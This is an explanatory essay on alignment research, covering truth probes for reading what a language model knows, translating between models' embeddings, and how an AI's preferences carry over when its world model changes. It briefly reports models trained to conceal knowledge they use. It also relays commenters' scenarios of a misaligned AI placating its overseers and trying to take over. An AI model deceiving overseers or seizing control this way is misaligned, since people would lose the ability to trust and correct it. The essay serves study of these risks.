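The best probe mostly followed the correct answer, recovering 89% of the gap between the performance expected of an untruthful reading and a truthful one. In the hardest test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then had a 0.79 chance of ranking a random true case above a random false one, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, but those in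 later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

This is good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer it doesn't give. But the experiment doesn't test for a human simulator, because the correct answer to each question was also what a well-informed person would say. Mallen and colleagues needed questions with known answers to measure success, so they couldn't test the cases where people most need help.

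Later experiments show that a probe can easily learn something other than truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. They collected 8,916 responses and tested whether eight existing probes followed the character's beliefs or those of the model's default assistant. Many probes failed, especially when true and false answers both appeared under the same character's instructions, so the probe couldn't use the instructions as a clue.

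To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues separated truth from three things that usually accompany it: being a likely response, agreeing with the character's beliefs, and following instructions. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]", so a probe that had learned to detect instruction-following would score "[11]" higher. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

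A new probe passed all three. Its training data covered elementary facts and included answers that conflicted with instructions. But von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly, so their data can't show whether the probe tracks the truth or what the assistant normally says. A designer who wants to detect hidden tampering needs a probe that tracks the truth, since the assistant learned much of what it says from people.

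Two more papers suggest caution. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. In *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers trained a probe on a model's first answer and applied it unchanged through the rest of the conversation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept after the user spoke again. A greenhouse reporter would be of little use if its reading of the plant changed when somebody contradicted the robot.

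Researchers can also recover a model's knowledge without looking inside it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. For example, one model replied as though it knew the user was female but denied knowing this when asked. The most effective techniques supplied the beginning of a reply and let the model continue it, which often led it to reveal the secret. *MechELK* (2026) works on internal representations instead, and found hidden knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. The researchers in the first study could recognize the secret because they had chosen it, whereas the designer of a vault or a greenhouse has no known answer to check against.

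### Translation without a dictionary

The methods above depend on people labelling examples. If different systems come to organize the world in the same way, a designer might instead match two models by their overall structure. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that large neural networks are converging on a common representation.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a strong version of this idea on text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models usually give the same text completely different numbers. The researchers wanted to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any pairs known to come from the same text.

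Their system, vec2vec, converts each model's embeddings into a shared space and from there into the other model's format. It learns from several requirements:

- A second network shouldn't be able to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones.
- An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own format should return unchanged.
- So should one that goes to the other model's format and back.
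- The relations between embeddings in a batch should survive translation.

For each pair of models, the researchers trained vec2vec on a million short passages per model, with no passage in common. They then translated embeddings of new texts and checked whether each result was closest to the right one among 8,192 candidates. Across 20 pairings of five text models, it was closest between 82% and 100% of the time. In six of the pairings, the models had the same underlying architecture, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly even without translation. In the other 14, untranslated embeddings matched no better than chance, so vec2vec had found a correspondence that comparing them directly didn't show.

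The method worked less well further from its training data. On medical records, the success rate for models with different architectures ranged from 1% to 60%. In one of the worst cases, the translated embeddings almost never picked out the right record, even though their average similarity to the correct embeddings was 0.82, where 1 means pointing in exactly the same direction. Translation into the embeddings of CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, succeeded at most 35% of the time. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. Reducing one model's share of the training data from 50,000 embeddings to 10,000 lowered the success rate on one pairing from 81% to 1%.

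Jha and colleagues' hypothesis covers networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of input, such as text, even if their data and architectures differ. Their results support it for text embeddings, but they are weaker evidence about a person and a machine, whose senses and training have much less in common.

### Matching structure and matching reference

Even a perfect translation between two models doesn't show that their variables refer to what we care about. Suppose two robots have identical cameras and each has learned a variable for "green image". A translator could match these variables exactly, and a green photo would fool both robots. Similarly, two text models may agree because they learned from the same kind of writing, including its mistakes.

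A structural match can also pair the wrong things. If the greenhouse has a left and a right plant with statistically identical histories, a translator that swaps them preserves every relation between them. It would meet all of vec2vec's requirements, but the robot would water the wrong plant. Real text is probably irregular enough to rule out most such swaps, and a single labelled example would rule out this one.

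Conversely, two variables can refer to the same thing even if their internal representations differ. The gardener may judge a plant's health by touching its leaves, and the robot by measuring sap pressure. Their representations might have little geometry in common, but both would change if the plant fell ill.

To find out what a variable tracks, a designer has to separate things that normally go together:

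| Plant | What a variable for "alive" should read | What a variable for "looks alive" should read |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, green leaves | Yes | Yes |
| Dead, brown leaves | No | No |
| Dead, dyed leaves | No | Yes |
| Alive but dormant, brown leaves | Yes | No |

Examples from the first two rows would leave the question open, however many there were. Examples from the last two rows can settle it for these two candidates if somebody can check the plant another way, such as by digging up its roots. The problem is harder when a robot knows of a deception that no human can detect, because nobody can label the examples.

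A variable that gives correct readings may still be a poor one to act on. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that features inside language models typically respond to only one concept, but changing a feature often affects many concepts. A thorough search for plans with high readings would also tend to find plans whose readings are mistakenly high, as it does with any other evaluator.

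## Carrying a preference over to a new model of the world

Suppose the gardener has found the robot's variable for "alive" and attached her preference to it. The robot keeps learning and later adopts a better model that has no such variable. Its utility function takes only states of the old model as input, so the robot can't use it to rank plans in the new model until the preference has been translated. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" for this situation.

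An agent that values only its camera images never faces such a crisis, because the set of possible images stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world, not the images.

### Diamonds and nuclei

Eliezer Yudkowsky's example is an agent told to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky chose this goal because it looks precise, so any remaining difficulty can't come from the vagueness of human values.

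Suppose the designers know about atoms but not nuclei. Every model the agent can consider is a list of atoms, in which the number 6 marks carbon. The utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. Then experiments reveal that atoms have parts.

If the agent can consider only atomic models, the simplest one that fits the new data may describe a universe containing an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms. This computer would simulate nuclear physics and send the results to the agent's sensors. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe outside the computer.

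Letting the agent consider nuclear models doesn't help if the utility function stays the same. Those models contain no type-6 objects, so the function returns 0 whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent gives nuclear models a probability of 0.999 and the giant computer 0.001. The nuclear models add 0 to the expected utility of every plan, so they don't affect which plan the agent chooses, and it acts as though the giant computer certainly existed.

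People would say that a carbon atom is any atom whose nucleus has six protons, and would keep counting carbon atoms on that basis. But the original goal doesn't specify whether to count both the nuclei with six neutrons and those with eight. Yudkowsky compares this to someone who has met only humans and rocks and then discovers chimpanzees. Biologists can describe a chimpanzee's brain in detail, but how much to care about chimpanzees is a question about values. He also expects agents to run into this problem long before they discover new physics, as soon as they start reorganizing their models to save computation.

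### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc's method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor reading with probabilities that depend on the new state. The old and new models can be compared because they share the same actions and readings. A state in one model corresponds to a state in the other if the same actions have corresponding effects on them and they produce similar readings.

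The method looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o given s) × U_old(o), summed over all old states o

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map ψ in the other direction. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) Each model should be able to stand in for the other. If we start from a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold if we start from an old state. He measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, added up over all starting states, and chooses φ and ψ to minimize

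Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where both sums run over all actions x. Tˣ is a model's table of transition probabilities under action x, and A is its table of sensor readings. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two A terms. This version follows his description in words.)

He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It ended in several different places, and he kept the best result of ten runs:

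| Square in the new corridor | Matching square in the old corridor | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each with probability of about 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at the right end. If the goal had been the third square of the original four, the same map would have given the fourth square of the new corridor a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. Someone who wanted the third square might not agree with those utilities.

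### Growing, dormant and dead

A simplified version of de Blanc's method works for the greenhouse plant. Unlike the full method, this illustration uses a single action, compares the models in only one direction and measures errors by subtraction.

The robot's old model has two states, "alive" and "dead". If the robot tends a living plant, it stays alive with probability 0.9, and a dead plant stays dead. The new model has three states, with these probabilities under tending:

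| State now | Growing next | Dormant next | Dead next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dormant | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot has to decide whether a dormant plant counts as alive. For each new state, we can compare the probabilities that the old and new models assign to the plant being alive at the next step, and add up the differences.

If dormant counts as alive, a growing plant has a 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 chance of being alive next, as the old model predicts. A dormant plant has a 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 chance, so the old model is off by 0.05. If dormant counts as dead, a growing plant has only a 0.7 chance of being alive next, and the old model is off by 0.2. For a dormant plant it is off by 0.6, because it predicts that a dead plant never grows again.

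| Starting state | Error if dormant counts as alive | Error if dormant counts as dead |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | 0 | 0.2 |
| Dormant | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Counting dormant plants as alive fits much better. The new utility function gives 1 to growing and dormant plants and 0 to dead ones, so the robot won't throw away a plant that is only dormant.

However, a map that counts all three states as dead has an even smaller error, 0, because the old model correctly predicts that "dead" is always followed by "dead". The robot would then have no reason to do anything. De Blanc's comparison in the other direction excludes this map. If we translate "alive" from the old model into any state of the new one, predict the next state and translate back, we always get "dead", while the old model gives a 0.9 chance of "alive".

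### What matching behaviour leaves out

The quantity that de Blanc minimizes doesn't include the utility function, so the map depends only on how states change and what the sensors show. The gardener may have valued something else. Suppose the new model includes a fungus that eats the plant from inside and keeps its shape and colour. If the fungus also survives with probability 0.9 when the robot waters it, it matches "alive" perfectly. The robot would then tend the fungus as carefully as the plant, which the gardener would not want.

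The method also gives the same utility to all new states that it maps to the same old state. The gardener might well prefer a growing plant to a dormant one, but she had no way to express this in the old model. Jeffrey's rule leaves similar freedom to an agent that values propositions, since it fixes only the weighted average of the two new values.

Several maps may fit equally well. Like vec2vec, the method could swap two plants that behave identically. It may also fail to settle how to value a state. If a dormant plant had a 0.1 chance of growing next, a 0.5 chance of staying dormant and a 0.4 chance of dying, the total error would be 0.3 whether dormant counted as alive or dead. If frost were coming, the robot might have to choose between cooling the plant into dormancy, which always works, and leaving it alone, with a 0.6 chance that it keeps growing and a 0.4 chance that it dies. Leaving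 it alone is worth 0.6, while cooling it is worth 1 if dormant counts as alive and 0 if dormant counts as dead. The better action therefore depends on the map, and the robot can't use the error to choose a map because both have the same error.

In other cases no good map exists. The method still returns the best one it can find, however bad, so a designer would need a separate rule for when to reject the result. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that researchers have treated several different problems as one. Some changes only make a model more or less detailed, such as the move from atoms to subatomic particles. Even these can be hard if the old and new descriptions have no common measure. Other changes keep the level of detail but alter the context, as when a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and very insulting in another. A goal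 may also have no object, as when a man without a sister asks a machine to find his sister. De Blanc's method is best suited to changes in detail. When the object doesn't exist, the method still looks for the nearest match in the new model, which in the sister's case is some other woman.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models. In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it premature to look for specific algorithms, because choosing a model already involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose value depends on which of the two distributions comes first. The method does make the problem concrete enough to find cases like the fungus.

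### How badly a translation can fail

Stuart Armstrong asked what would happen if an AI got the translation wrong, and ranked the possibilities by danger:

| Result | Armstrong's assessment |
|---|---|
| The AI can no longer make sense of the world | Harmless, but very unlikely |
| Its preference is scrambled and its actions can't affect its score | Low danger |
| Its preference is scrambled and its actions can affect its score | Very high danger, though people may notice the change |
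| Its preference resembles the old one with a lot of noise | The greatest danger, because the change is hard to notice |
| Its preference resembles the old one with a little noise | Probably still dangerous, though some built-in precautions may go on working |

He considers the first result unlikely because the AI presumably changed its model based on its own observations and reasoning, so it should understand the new one. He ranks a noisy copy of the old preference above a scrambled one because a machine with bizarre goals might reveal them.

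Commenters thought he was too optimistic about scrambled preferences, because an AI about as clever as its overseers would see the advantage of keeping them happy, whatever its goals were. They also doubted that an AI with almost no influence over its score would remain inactive. One gave the example of an AI that cares only about moving a speck of dust on a distant planet, and only if the planet meets some very unlikely condition. It would still try to take over the universe in case such a planet exists. The diamond agent that bets everything on the giant computer behaves similarly. Another commenter suggested that if the main preference stopped guiding the AI, a subsystem, such as the one that manages its memory, might keep pursuing its own narrow task and end up in control.

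### Model splintering

Armstrong later gave a more general account of such changes, which he calls model splintering. In his account, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments in which it is valid, and probabilities that connect the features. A refinement is a new model that covers at least the same environments and is better in some way, for instance more accurate. A map q takes environments in the refined model back to those in the old one. To refactor a reward function R is to find a function R* on the new model that agrees with it wherever the old model applies:

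R*(e) = R(q(e))

The reward splinters if there is no single natural way to do this.

Suppose the robot's old model recorded only whether each plant was green, and its reward was the number of green plants. The new model also records whether the roots take up water. So far, every green plant has taken up water and no brown plant has. The robot could therefore count green plants, count plants that take up water, or use a weighted sum such as 0.4 × the first count + 0.6 × the second, and each would give the same reward as before. Then it finds a dormant plant that is brown but still takes up water. This plant is worth 0, 1 or 0.6, depending on which function the robot has chosen.

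Adding a feature doesn't always splinter the reward. If green and drinking always went together in the wider world too, the choice would make no difference. But without the word "natural", almost any change would count as splintering, because the robot could always use a function such as "green plants except the one by the door". Armstrong suggests using simplicity to rule out such functions, but leaves open how to measure it.

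Armstrong also points out that a series of natural steps can hide an ambiguity. Suppose the robot leaves the greenhouse while it still records only colour. "Count the green plants" is then the obvious way to extend its reward to the outside world. If it later learns about roots, it will see no reason to reconsider, because its current reward is clearly about colour, even though the original reward could equally have been about roots. He concludes that an agent should compare each new model with the one from its training, not just with the previous one.

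His practical proposal is that an agent should become more cautious or ask people for guidance when its reward splinters. It would need only a reasonable way to take the next step, not a preference that covers every possible universe. People often handle their own values this way. "Honour", for example, once seemed to be a single thing worth having, but it has since split into several more specific ideas that people value differently.

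A commenter noted that some failures involve no change of model. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs may call a white cat a dog, although it uses the same features as before. The warning can therefore miss failures. For example, a robot that never learns about roots will find no splintering and will discard the dormant plant without asking.

### A fixed coarse model

Kosoy's proposal avoids having to translate a preference after the agent learns something. The designer writes a coarse model of the things the preference is about, and this model never changes. It has a set of states, a starting state and a reward r for each state. For each state and action, it gives a range of probabilities for what happens next, so it can leave much unspecified.

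The agent's hypotheses about the world can be much more detailed, but each must come with an interpretation map ι from its own states to the coarse ones. The map must take the hypothesis's starting state to the coarse starting state, and the hypothesis's predictions, when translated by ι, must fall within the ranges the coarse model allows. The reward for a detailed state s is then r(ι(s)).

In the greenhouse, suppose the coarse model starts with a living plant. A tended living plant stays alive with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, and a dead plant stays dead. The three-state model starts with a growing plant, so "growing" must map to "alive". "Dead" must map to "dead", because otherwise a dead plant would count as alive and stay alive with certainty, which is above the allowed range. "Dormant" must then map to "alive", because otherwise a growing plant would have only a 0.7 chance of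 staying alive. Under this map, the only one permitted, tended growing plants stay alive with probability 0.9 and tended dormant plants with probability 0.85.

The robot therefore has a way to value dormant plants before it finds any evidence that they exist. It could later learn about cells and molecules, and each new hypothesis would specify which arrangements count as a living plant. The designer doesn't need to know any of this in advance. Similarly, Kosoy says that if she cares about people, her utility function includes a model of what a person is, with many free parameters and perhaps a fuzzy boundary.

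De Blanc also imagined a designer translating the utility function into every possible model before turning the agent on. De Blanc's method would accept the nearest match for each model, however poor, whereas Kosoy's excludes hypotheses that don't fit.

This means the agent can never learn that the coarse model is wrong. If the gardener had set the survival probability at exactly 0.9, no map would have worked, and the robot could never have adopted the three-state model, however strong the evidence. With the wider range, the robot can adopt it but still can't believe that a dead plant has come back to life, so if a plant that looked dead sprouts, the robot has to conclude that it was alive all along. That is sensible for plants, but if a believer in ancestral ghosts wrote a coarse model in which the ghosts always exist, an agent using it could never consider a world without them.

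Wider ranges allow more hypotheses but also more maps. If a tended living plant could stay alive with any probability from 0 to 1, and a dead one could revive, the robot could consider two versions of the three-state model, one in which dormant plants count as alive and one in which they count as dead. Both versions predict the same observations, so no evidence could favour either, and the robot's values would depend on the prior probabilities it gave them. Kosoy leaves open what guarantees are possible when observations can't distinguish between hypotheses.

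Demski worried that an agent that has such a vague model of the microscopic world and prepares for the worst would avoid every unusual experiment in case it destroyed everything. Kosoy replied that only the coarse model is this vague, and that the hypotheses that refine it can be much more definite and could even give exact probabilities. Demski also asked what the coarse model would contain for someone who wants beautiful things to exist whether or not anybody sees them. Kosoy doubted that this preference is clear enough to formalize, and asked for an example as simple as diamonds.

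### Rescuing a utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes a rule for people and machines whose values seem threatened by a new theory. If something they value turns out to consist of certain parts, they should by default value those parts, suitably arranged, as much as they valued the whole.

Yudkowsky imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members might conclude that the universe contains no real heat, and despair. Yudkowsky thinks they would be confusing a discovery with a value judgement. Learning what heat consists of doesn't imply that heat can be valuable only if it has no parts. He suggests that someone who had always known what heat was, and had never heard that this was a reason for despair, would probably value warm summers like everyone else.

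He recommends the rule but doesn't claim that logic requires it. Someone who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as someone who came to value the motion of particles. He is addressing people who haven't yet decided and may find it unattractive to end up valuing nothing.

The rule gives the expected answer for diamonds, which consist of carbon nuclei and electrons, and for plants, which can be alive while growing or dormant. It also handles the fungus better than de Blanc's method, since a living plant doesn't consist of fungus. But applying it requires knowing what consists of what, and it doesn't always give a single answer. For example, if the species had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers, it could value both phenomena separately or decide that it had only ever cared about one.

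People may also have based their theories of what is good on a mistake. Suppose the species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, the species could search for whatever most resembles it, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky instead recommends going back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory and attaching those to the new physics. De Blanc's method might also work well here, because the energy of moving particles spreads from hot things to cold ones much as caloric was supposed to.

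The difference matters more when nothing in the new model behaves like the old object. Yudkowsky's example is someone who thinks that "good" means "what God wants" and then stops believing in God. She could look for the nearest thing to a god and obey that, or she could return to the feelings about right and wrong that her theory of "good" was meant to explain. He finds the second option more appealing.

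Deciding how much to discard is harder. A belief in private property may survive the discovery that property consists of atoms, because it never depended on denying this. Other valuable beliefs grew out of what Yudkowsky regards as factual mistakes. He notes that Christian theology seems to have helped bring about opposition to slavery, so a rule that discarded every moral belief with a mistaken origin could discard some of the best ones. He lists several possible rules and doesn't choose between them.

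### Old models in human heads

Wei Dai doubts that people have ever carried out a full translation. In 2012 he described a robot that collects spare change and models the world as everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with modern particle physics. The robot's utility function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, and the new model doesn't provide one, so the robot crashes.

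Dai thinks people are in a similar position. Their everyday models divide the world into themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and treat a person's pain as a label attached to that person, though physics contains no such labels. A person can be selfish by giving special treatment to one object in the everyday model, but a machine that modeled the world as particles would first need a detailed description of itself.

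Pärnpuu's main human example is a Christian who loses her faith but keeps helping the poor for other reasons. Dai doesn't think that losing faith is a severe ontological crisis, if it is one at all. A world of people and matter is much the same kind of world with or without a god, and very different from one that contains only particles.

According to Dai, people avoid the crisis by keeping their old model and values and using physics only for particular predictions. An engineer can use quantum mechanics to design a camera without working out which patterns of particles count as a happy customer. This has worked well so far, but Dai doubts it would work in a future where minds could have countless copies or merge into groups with no clear boundaries.

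He hopes that a general method for moving between models might solve several ethical problems at once, but he also takes seriously the possibility that no such method exists. Evolution put human models together piecemeal, so any translation of them into physics might be arbitrary. In that case, people who object to arbitrary values would have some reason for despair.

One commenter replied to Dai that human values already apply to the physical world. Physical events determine what is in a person's model, and the model determines her judgement, so we can combine these steps into a function from physical events to judgements. This function would translate her values into any model detailed enough to include her. But it would preserve her errors of perception, so a photo that fooled the gardener would be worth as much as a living plant.
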